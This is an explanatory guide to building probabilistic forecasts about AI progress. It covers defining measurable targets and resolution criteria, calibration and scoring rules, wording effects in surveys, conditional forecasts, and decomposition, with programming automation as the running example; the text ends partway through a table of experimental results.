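# How to structure a probabilistic forecast about AI: target, trend, bottlenecks, enablers and historical analogues

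## What a probabilistic forecast is and what its parts do

A probabilistic forecast states how likely each possible outcome is. For example, a weather forecast that gives a 70% chance of rain also gives a 30% chance of a dry day. Researchers, companies and governments now make such forecasts about artificial intelligence because they have to plan for abilities that AI systems may gain soon, late or never. Before assigning probabilities, a careful forecaster usually defines a target (the exact event or number in question), then examines the past trend, bottlenecks that could slow it, enablers that could speed it up, and historical analogues.

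People often start by asking "When will AI take over programming?" and usually answer with a date. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing all code within a year, as Fore reported in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025). An answer like that is hard to use. It is unclear whether "all code" includes repairs to a bank's forty-year-old payment system or only new code at technology companies, whether AI has taken over if a person still reads every line before it goes live, and how sure Amodei was. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the same question of confidence about another of Anthropic's dated predictions. Phrases such as "we expect" suggest a probability above 50%, but not all of Anthropic's statements read that way.

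A forecast given only as a year also leaves out which statistic the year represents. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years. Newspapers later reported that the group had pushed its prediction back. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several of these articles compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The forecasts had moved, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had shifted his median for human-level AI from 2028 to the end of 2030. But a reader who took 2027 as the starting point would have misjudged the size of the change and wrongly believed that the group had once been confident about 2027.

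### Belief spread over dates

The probability in such a forecast is a degree of belief, meaning how confident the forecaster is given the available evidence. For example, someone who gives an event a 30% chance should think it fair to risk $3 to gain $7 if the event happens. The probability can't be a frequency, because nobody can rerun the 2030s and count how often AI takes over programming. Two people can assign different probabilities based on the same evidence without either making an arithmetic mistake.

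To answer a question about timing, a forecaster has to spread 100% over all the possible dates, with some share left for "never". The AI Futures Project did this for a version of the programming question in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI whose developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the three authors gives this a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

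Those two numbers put the median before January 2030, since the probability has passed 50% by then. Another 20% falls in the following five years, and the last 20% covers everything later, including never. The numbers also imply that if January 2030 comes without an Automated Coder, the author should put the chance of arrival by 2035 at 50%, barring other news, because half of the remaining 40% falls in those five years.

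Forecasters often summarise a distribution with an 80% interval, which runs from the date by which they give a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which they give a 90% chance. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later, so a plan that covers only the most likely term has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

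Ord's complaint is that "2030" or "four years" conveys almost none of this, since most listeners will hear something like "three to five years". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends giving two points on the distribution in place of the median. Applied to a 2023 survey of AI researchers, this produces "20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103" for the automation of all tasks or occupations. (The survey is old enough that the years are of historical interest only.)

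The same survey shows that such numbers can depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave a probability for a fixed year, and the other half gave a year for a fixed probability. The two formats should produce consistent answers, but for the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent in the first group gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the second group gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. A forecaster can guard against this by asking the question both ways and checking whether the answers agree.

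### Calibration and scoring

Even if degrees of belief are personal, forecasts can be wrong. A single forecast is hard to fault, but errors show up over a long series. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% come true.

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published an early check of probabilistic forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He sorted 85 rain forecasts by the probability the forecaster had given. When the forecast was between 0 and 19%, it rained 7% of the time, which is within that range. When it was between 80 and 100%, it rained only half the time. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but was far too sure of rain.

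Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call the missing quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecast is, and argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

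A scoring rule rewards both at once. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits to a 1952 proposal by Good, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Both are penalties in this form, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives the arrival of an Automated Coder by some date a 5% chance and another gives it 30%:

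| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Log, if it happens | Log, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

Other sources may define these scores differently. Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for the event and for its absence, which doubles the figures (to about 1.8 and 0.98 if the event happens). *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that "Brier score" now commonly refers to half of Brier's original quantity. Some writers also flip the sign so that higher scores are better.

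Why square the gap? The obvious rule would pay forecasters the probability they gave to what happened. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online forecasting text, explains that this naive rule pushes people towards 0 and 1. Someone who believes 30% and says so can expect a reward of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58; by saying 0% the same person can expect 0.70. The rule pays for exaggeration. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *p* and states *q* faces an expected penalty of

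*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second vanishes only when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and the logarithmic score is also strictly proper. This property also lets scoring rules define a degree of belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that Savage used them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, with a person's probability defined as the number they would choose to state when facing such a penalty.

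The two rules treat extreme probabilities differently. If an event happens, having lowered its forecast from 5% to 1% raises the Brier score only from 0.90 to 0.98, but raises the logarithmic score from 3.0 to 4.6, and a forecast of 0% makes the logarithmic score infinite. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. The rules can also rank forecasters differently when there are more than two outcomes, such as when a forecaster divides the future into several periods. In MacKay's football example, one person gives win, draw and loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. When the team wins, the second person gets the better logarithmic score because they put more on the win, but the first gets the better Brier score, which also depends on how the remaining probability was spread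 over the outcomes that did not happen.

The average Brier score also splits into parts that show a forecaster what to improve. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions, giving 50 of them a 10% chance and the other 50 a 70% chance. Five events in the first group happen and 25 in the second, so the average score is 0.19. Since 30 of the 100 events happened, someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which measures how uncertain the questions were. Telling likelier events from less likely ones improved the forecaster's score by 0.04. Poor calibration worsened it by 0.02, because the forecaster was overconfident in the second group, giving 70% to events that happened 50% of the time.

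None of this works well on a single event. Something with a 5% chance happens one time in twenty, so when it happens, that counts as evidence but does not refute the person who said 5%. The two logarithmic scores in the table differ by 1.8, the logarithm of 6, because the second forecaster gave the event six times the probability that the first did. A sixfold ratio is worth noticing, but luck could easily account for it, and MacKay stresses that skill shows only over many predictions. Comparing scores across different sets of questions also means little, because some sets are easier. Both are problems for AI forecasting, where the questions people care most about are few and slow to settle.

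### Four terms from AI forecasting

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, such as a few hundred programming problems with automatic tests, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, list both among the indicators a forecaster might extrapolate, alongside talent, investment and economic impact. Even compute has to be defined carefully because, as Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, a count of operations depends on their numerical precision and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two.

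A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes from year to year.

Superforecasters are people who repeatedly finished near the top of forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues in the 2010s, mostly on political and economic questions that settled within months. Their skill on such questions is well established, but Sempere doubts how far it carries over to AI in ten or twenty years. Forecasters improve through fast feedback, which distant questions don't provide. The habits that win short tournaments may even do harm. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, forecasters who say "about 0%" will outscore those who say 2% for decades, until it happens.

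### The five parts

The forecaster still has to get the probabilities from somewhere. Each of the five parts answers a different question.

| Part | Question | For programming |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What exactly would count, by when, and how will anyone check? | An Automated Coder at a leading AI company by a stated date |
| Trend | Where does past progress lead if it continues? | Growth in the length of coding task that AI can finish |
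| Bottlenecks | What could hold the whole back, however much the rest improves? | Human review of code; shortage of compute |
| Enablers | What could make progress faster than the trend implies? | AI that speeds up AI research |
| Historical analogues | How did comparable changes go? | Earlier automation of skilled work |

The trend is often a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, compares the situation to a pan of water that shows no bubbles but has warmed from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit. An observer who knows that water boils at 212° can expect it to boil. With programming, people disagree about which measure to track and what level it would have to reach, which is one reason a forecast needs its other parts.

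Forecasters assembled this practice from older ones. Tetlock's research on judgment contributed the insistence on asking questions that can be settled, scoring forecasts, and starting from historical frequencies. Technology forecasting, which developed around industrial and defence planning, contributed trend extrapolation and structured ways of polling experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined the two for AI in a research agenda published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2021. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 rated the importance of questions and methods from 1 to 5. Combinations of statistics and judgment ranked highest among the methods, with a mean of 4.52, followed by identifying clear targets at 4.29. Extrapolation averaged 4.07, and calibration training came last at 2.79. Only six or seven people rated each of these methods, so the ranking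 shows what a few informed people thought in 2020 and doesn't establish which methods work.

There is no standard procedure, and well-known forecasts give the parts very different weights. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* contrasts two of them. Ajeya Cotra modelled how AI development works, using the human brain as an analogy for what advanced AI would require. Tom Davidson left out most of this detail and treated the effort to build human-level AI as a series of trials that had so far failed. His central estimate was an 8% chance of success by 2036. Cotra's approach can use much more evidence about AI itself, but it fails if the model of how AI develops is wrong. Davidson's depends less on any such model but also responds less to developments in the field.

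Sempere's more basic worry, which applies to every variant, is that probabilities help only if the forecaster has thought of the possibility that turns out to be true. In AI, forecasters may often not have done so. Sempere's example is the rise of large language models, which observers generally failed to foresee. Sempere still prefers forecasting to scenario planning, which can assume even more about how events will unfold and may give no sign when all the scenarios are wrong.

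## Choosing a target that can be measured

"AI takes over programming by 2030" is too vague to be a target, because two people could agree on every fact about 2030 and still disagree about whether it had come true. Decision analysts check for this with the clairvoyant test. They ask whether someone who could see the whole future, but couldn't read minds, could answer the question without first asking what it meant. A clairvoyant could give the closing price of a share on a certain day, but would have to ask whose programming AI must take over, and how much of it.

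Even claims about the present can be too vague to check. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so no observation could show whether they were right.

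### What a complete target contains

A question that passes the clairvoyant test usually specifies seven things. The example in the table uses results from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which AI counts | Any single model that METR has tested |
| Task | What the AI has to do | Software tasks from a stated version of METR's test |
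| Threshold | How well it has to do it | 80% success on tasks that take a human expert eight hours |
| Conditions | What tools, help and budget it gets | No human help once a task has started |
| Date | By when | 31 December 2028 |
| Source | Where the answer will come from | METR's published results |
| Judge | Who rules on unclear cases | A named person with no stake in the answer |

Together, the written rules that decide whether the target has occurred, or what value it took, are its resolution criteria.

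Loose claims about AI leave most details of the target open. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) illustrates this with a template in which "some" AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields of mathematics, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each way of filling in the blanks gives a different forecast, and one version can come true years before another. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) credits this framing to the mathematician Terence Tao. The template doesn't specify a source or a judge, but a project called First Proof helps with both. Working mathematicians contribute batches of ten research problems whose solutions they know but have never posted online, so they can check an AI's answer and the AI can't have found the solution on the internet.

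The choice of system matters because models can differ in what they achieve. Within days of Huang's statement, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. But a stronger internal model had found the proof, so AGI Society did not count it as something GPT-6 Astra could do.

Test conditions can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts AI systems into unfamiliar games without instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The question "Will an AI score 90% by September 2026?" would therefore have had two correct answers. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) specifies more of the conditions in its forecast, which gives AI an 80%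 chance of playing Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. The AI can't have special training for the game, and the surrounding software can't give it more guidance than an earlier public experiment did. A judge might still have to decide how well a typical ten-year-old plays.

Naming the source that will be used to resolve a question makes the question checkable, but also changes it slightly. The betting exchange Tradesports once offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, so bettors were in effect forecasting whether the department would confirm a launch. North Korea did launch a missile, but the department would not confirm it, and those who had bet on a launch lost. For questions that run for many years, it helps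 to name a second source, since the first may close or change its methods.

### How resolution criteria go wrong

*Best practices for question writing*, from the AI Forecasting Dictionary, lists several ways a question can miss what its writer wanted to know.

Ambiguity is the most familiar problem. Sempere mentions a colleague who knew of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI". Everyday words can be just as ambiguous. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide.

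An underspecified question is worded clearly enough, but its rules don't cover something that could well happen. Suppose a question resolves "yes" if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. If an article finds that the software makes fewer errors in business meetings but more almost everywhere else, the rules don't determine how the question resolves.

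A resolution is spurious when an event fits a question's wording but isn't what the question was meant to measure. A question about a fatal incident in the South China Sea, meant to track military tension, could resolve "yes" because a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. Similarly, a question about whether the US government will nationalize an AI lab could technically resolve "yes" if the government nationalized Ford to rescue its car factories, because it would also acquire Ford's self-driving research division.

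A trivial pathway is harder to spot, because the question may look fine until someone tries to forecast it. The dictionary's example asks when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. The game tests physical reasoning, but so few people entered the yearly competition that performance had declined. The date therefore depended mostly on whether someone with enough money and skill would try. One fix is to let the question also resolve "yes" if a panel of experts thinks it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a system. This brings the question closer to its intended subject, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgment.

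Badly set parameters can make an otherwise sound question uninformative. Forecasts of when AI could do 100% of jobs may differ greatly from forecasts for 99.999%, because a few odd occupations (the dictionary's example is underwater basket weaving) could remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons. Asking whether the world would spend less than $100 trillion on AI research in 2020 would have been useless because the answer was obvious. A threshold is most useful when forecasters are unsure which side of it the outcome will fall on.

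Some questions reward dishonest answers even under a proper scoring rule. For example, forecasters who expect to be scored only if the world survives get the best score by giving the end of the world the lowest probability the platform allows.

### Capability, deployment and effects on society

A question can satisfy all of these rules and still be about the wrong thing. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to forecasters having different targets in mind. Some forecast technical capability, others deployment, and others the transformation of society.

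For programming, capability means that an AI could do a software engineer's work. Deployment means that companies hand the work over, which also depends on cost, trust and legal liability. The effects on society include changes to engineers' jobs and to the amount of useful software. Each can happen without the next. A study covered by Ars Technica and logged in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found in October 2026 that AI coding agents led to more code but not to more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains. Those companies had deployed the agents without getting the effect they presumably wanted.

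Even deployment can be hard to define, because new technology often replaces an activity without imitating it. Sempere points out that portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls. Similarly, people might one day get an AI to produce what they need on the spot instead of commissioning a program, and this change might not be included in a count of "programming jobs automated".

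The right target depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. A student considering a computer science degree mostly needs to know about deployment and jobs, and can't infer these from a capability forecast because past technologies often took decades to spread. A team guarding against AI that improves itself inside a laboratory needs to know about capability, perhaps long before AI visibly affects employment.

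Careful definitions won't remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organization, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### How wording moves the answer

Wording can change forecasts even when the target seems to stay the same. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning all occupations.

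Both survey questions asked about feasibility, although Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the second question requiring economic deployment as well as capability. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to fill every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The gap may arise because "every task" makes respondents think of things like writing an essay, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and judges. The effect is stable. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, remarked that the two questions had got very different answers "as always".

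The wording also affects how much opinion seems to have changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier for the question about tasks and 48 years earlier for the question about occupations. Adamczewski's range of 2048 to 2103 is so wide partly because it pools the answers to both questions.

People can also change a target by accident when they report a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first reported this share as a probability and later corrected it. The two differ because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will and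 a 77% chance that no one will.

### The "weakly general AI" question

One of the best-known AI forecasting questions shows many of these problems at once. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus for a date. To count, a system has to meet four criteria:

- It can reliably pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human) of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots.
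- It does well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

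It must also be a single system and not a bundle of specialized ones.

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). These are three different models, so his list would not have settled the question even with the game added. Newer models are far stronger than all three, but some of the criteria depend on more than ability. AI companies rarely disclose how many SAT exams were in their training data, and a judge in a Turing test can identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its maker forbids, even if it converses like a human.

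Montezuma's Revenge looks like a trivial pathway. An AI company has little to gain from getting its general-purpose model through a 1980s game under these exact conditions, so the date may depend on when somebody decides to try. But some people defend the criterion, and it is the only one of the four that requires the system to learn a new skill from limited experience.

The question was still open in late October 2026, when the median on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. About a year earlier, the median had been 17 October 2027, so it moved six weeks earlier over twelve months of rapid AI progress. Over roughly the same period, the median for a companion question with a much more demanding definition of general AI moved from June 2033 to November 2030. A date that is already close has less room to move, which may explain part of the difference. The 2027 date is a forecast of when one system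 will satisfy this particular list and someone will document it, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast of "weak AGI" in any ordinary sense.

### Three targets for programming

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest measure to understand. It was also the subject of Amodei's forecasts, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as missed. Such a grade depends on whose code is counted and on who is credited with a line that an AI suggested and a person then edited. If AI tools produce longer programs than people would, the share rises without any more work getting done. The share also doesn't measure who chooses what to build, which people might still do even if AI wrote 95% of the code.

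Most figures of this kind come from companies that sell or have bought the tools, and people who can profit from a number may try to influence it. Traders on a prediction market once bet on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Somebody tipped him on a live stream to delete tweets, and several traders each made more than $10,000.

A time-horizon threshold is a much clearer target. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes with a given probability. In the spring of 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR publishes the results, so a clairvoyant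 could answer the question with little clarification beyond which version of the test to use. The version matters because the newer version 1.1 shows a faster trend than version 1.0. The larger weakness is that success on set tasks doesn't establish that a company could manage without engineers.

The Automated Coder comes closer to what people mean by taking over programming. AI reaches this threshold when a developer would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so the definition covers everything that makes engineers useful, including work that no benchmark tests. But no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders can't observe what it would do, and its own managers might disagree. Layoffs aren't reliable evidence either. A company could pass the threshold and keep every engineer because they still add something, or dismiss many of them to save money long before AI could replace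 them.

The definition also compares losing the engineers with losing the AI, so an AI can meet it without being able to replace the engineers fully. Suppose a company produces 10 units of software a month with both engineers and AI, 2 with AI alone and 1 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder, even though losing the engineers would cut its output by 80%. A forecaster who means "AI can do all the coding unaided" would need a stricter target.

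A forecaster can use the time horizon as evidence about the Automated Coder, but the link between them is a matter of judgment. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would probably need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had been so impressive. This change in the required time horizon was separate from any change in how fast AI's time horizon was growing.

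### Relevance against measurability

The three candidates illustrate a common trade-off, which is that the easier a question is to check, the further it often is from what people care about. A short calculation shows the drawback of using a distant proxy.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 40% chance of arriving by some date, and a proxy question closes on the same day. If the Automated Coder has arrived, the proxy has a 90% chance of resolving "yes". If it hasn't, the chance is 20%. The proxy's overall chance of resolving "yes" is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Of that, 0.36 comes from cases where the Automated Coder has arrived, so a "yes" raises the forecaster's 40% to 75%, and a "no" lowers it to about 8%. Suppose instead that the proxy is looser, as the share of code might be, and has a 60% chance of resolving "yes" even without an Automated Coder. A "yes" then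 raises the forecaster's probability only from 40% to 50%, even if the proxy is measured perfectly.

One option is to ask several overlapping questions and combine them into an index. Sempere commends *Future Indices*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that takes this approach. For programming, an index might include a time-horizon threshold, the number of software engineers that leading AI companies employ, and the share of code changes that go live without human review. These measures have different faults, which may partly cancel out. An index of three coding benchmarks would be much less useful, since all three could mislead in the same way.

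The rule for combining the questions matters too. Metaculus's four criteria resemble an index, except that a single system has to meet all of them. The question therefore resolves only once the last criterion is met, and doesn't record progress when only three of the four have been met. An average would record that progress, but someone has to choose the weights. Sempere lists other drawbacks: the extra questions take work to write, near-duplicates are dull to forecast, and concepts such as "disempowering humanity" stay ambiguous however many questions are asked about them.

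Another option is to leave the question somewhat vague and let a trusted judge resolve it according to its intent. This avoids results like the one at Tradesports. It works as long as forecasters can guess how the judge will decide, which is harder when the answer is decades away.

A question needs to define who counts as carefully as it defines the threshold. If a question about "leading AI companies" names today's leaders, it might miss a newcomer that overtakes them. Sempere's forecasting group instead counted any lab that, within the past two years, had trained a model with at least 1% of the compute of the largest training run up to that time. That rule can stay current as the industry changes, provided that somebody still publishes the data.

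### Conditional targets

Many AI forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project's dates for the Automated Coder assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted. Such conditions let forecasters who know about AI leave the prediction of wars and legislation to others. To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, someone has to estimate how likely the condition is. If an event has a 60% chance when the condition holds and 30% when it doesn't, and the condition has a 75% chance of holding, the overall probability is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 53%.

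The drawback of a conditional forecast is that nobody can score it if the condition fails. It can also be hard to tell whether the condition has failed. For example, if a company delays a model by a month for safety tests, it may be unclear whether development is still going as fast as is technically feasible. Sempere describes a worse case, in which a forecast causes its own condition to fail. If people hear that a disaster is likely unless they take precautions, they may take them, and then no one will learn whether the forecast was right.

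Sarma and colleagues nevertheless want more conditional forecasts, because a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. But a conditional forecast may not show this either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from US politics. Someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may be yes simply because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then persist, even if electing them would not hurt the economy.

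The same problem arises when someone asks how a law restricting AI development would affect the arrival of an Automated Coder. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Suppose also that fast progress alarms legislators, so the law has a 60% chance of passing if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The table gives made-up probabilities of an Automated Coder by 2030.

| | With the law | Without the law |
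|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 70% | 90% |
| Slow progress | 10% | 20% |

The law makes an early Automated Coder less likely in both rows. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 futures, the law passes in 350, and 300 of those have fast progress. An Automated Coder arrives in 215 of the 350, or 61%. Of the 650 futures without the law, 200 have fast progress, and an Automated Coder arrives in 270 of the 650, or 42%. The conditional forecast is higher with the law because fast progress is more common in the futures where it passes, not because the law speeds AI up. To estimate the law's causal effect, the forecaster has to hold the mix of fast and slow progress constant. If the law passed in all 1,000 futures, an Automated Coder would arrive in 40% of them, and if it passed in none, in 55%.

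Alexander suggests getting from conditional forecasts to causal ones by making a separate forecast for each combination of the variables that matter. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster, but an AI could forecast them all at modest expense. The method still depends on someone having thought of the right variables, and nobody can check the result in the real world, because only one of the futures happens. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are therefore testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

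## Breaking the question into parts

Even with a precise target, a forecaster may have little idea what probability to give it. Forecasters often respond with decomposition, which means splitting the forecast into parts, judging each separately and recombining the results. How to recombine them depends on what kind of parts they are.

### Steps, factors and lines of evidence

Some outcomes require several things to happen. Suppose a company will have an Automated Coder only if its AI can finish long programming tasks (A), can check its own work (B) and costs little enough to run in large numbers (C). The chance of all three is

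P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If A has a 70% chance, B has an 80% chance if A happens, and C has a 90% chance if both happen, then by the chain rule the chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%.

Other targets are quantities. A Fermi estimate builds a quantity from factors that are easier to guess. To estimate the yearly cost of having AI do a company's programming, a forecaster might multiply 200,000 tasks by three attempts per task and $5 per attempt, which gives $3 million. To turn this estimate into a probability, the forecaster has to put a range on each factor and work out how often the resulting cost would be less than, say, the engineers' salaries.

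A trend and a historical analogue are separate lines of evidence about the same outcome, so the forecaster has to weigh their probabilities against each other instead of multiplying them. Suppose the trend in time horizons suggests a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by some date, and the history of automation suggests 20%. Weighing the two will usually give an estimate between 20% and 60%. Multiplying them gives 12%, which is lower than either line of evidence supports. Multiplication would make sense if an Automated Coder required two events, one with each probability.

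A list of relevant topics becomes a decomposition only when it has a rule for turning answers about those topics into a forecast. Metaculus once outlined the drivers of AI progress under compute, algorithms and data, with branches for things like export restrictions and progress in neuroscience. Such an outline helps people find questions to ask, but it doesn't include a rule for combining the answers.

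### Why splitting should help

The argument for decomposition has four premises:

1. People know things about the parts that they don't use when judging the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of estimating the circulation of a new magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they had no idea, but would also be confident that the number was between 1,000 and 100 million.
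2. People can estimate each part with less relative error than the whole.
3. Errors in different parts tend to cancel out.
4. The rule for recombining the parts is correct, and written arithmetic applies it more reliably than intuition does.

The second and third premises are the most likely to fail. Suppose a direct guess is typically off by a factor of 10, and the forecaster replaces it with the product of four estimates that are each typically off by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel, and the product will typically be off by a factor of about 4. (On a logarithmic scale, the typical combined error grows with the square root of the number of estimates.) But if all four errors go in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 16, which is worse than the direct guess. This is a particular risk in forecasts about AI, because someone who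 is too optimistic about AI progress will probably be too optimistic in every estimate.

### What the experiments found

For *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon asked 151 business school students to estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970. About half guessed directly. The others answered smaller questions, such as what percentage of families owned cameras, and those answers together determined the estimate. The researchers measured each error as a ratio, so if the true value was 10, guesses of 2 and 50 were both off by a factor of 5.

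The experiment included 13 comparisons between guessing a quantity directly and splitting the question into parts, using five quantities and three groups of students. Splitting did significantly better in nine comparisons and worse in one. For US tobacco production, 64% of the direct guesses were off by a factor of 10 or more, compared with 20% of the guesses made by splitting. Splitting made little difference for the number of families in the country, which students could already guess fairly well.

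MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting a question helps mainly with large, unfamiliar numbers, which people have little feel for. They mention a misprint in the 1975 paper that turned 66.5 million postcards into 66.5 billion, a figure that other papers repeated and nobody questioned. They recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and gave them ten problems. The table shows the factor by which the answers were typically off.

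| Quantity | Direct guess | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
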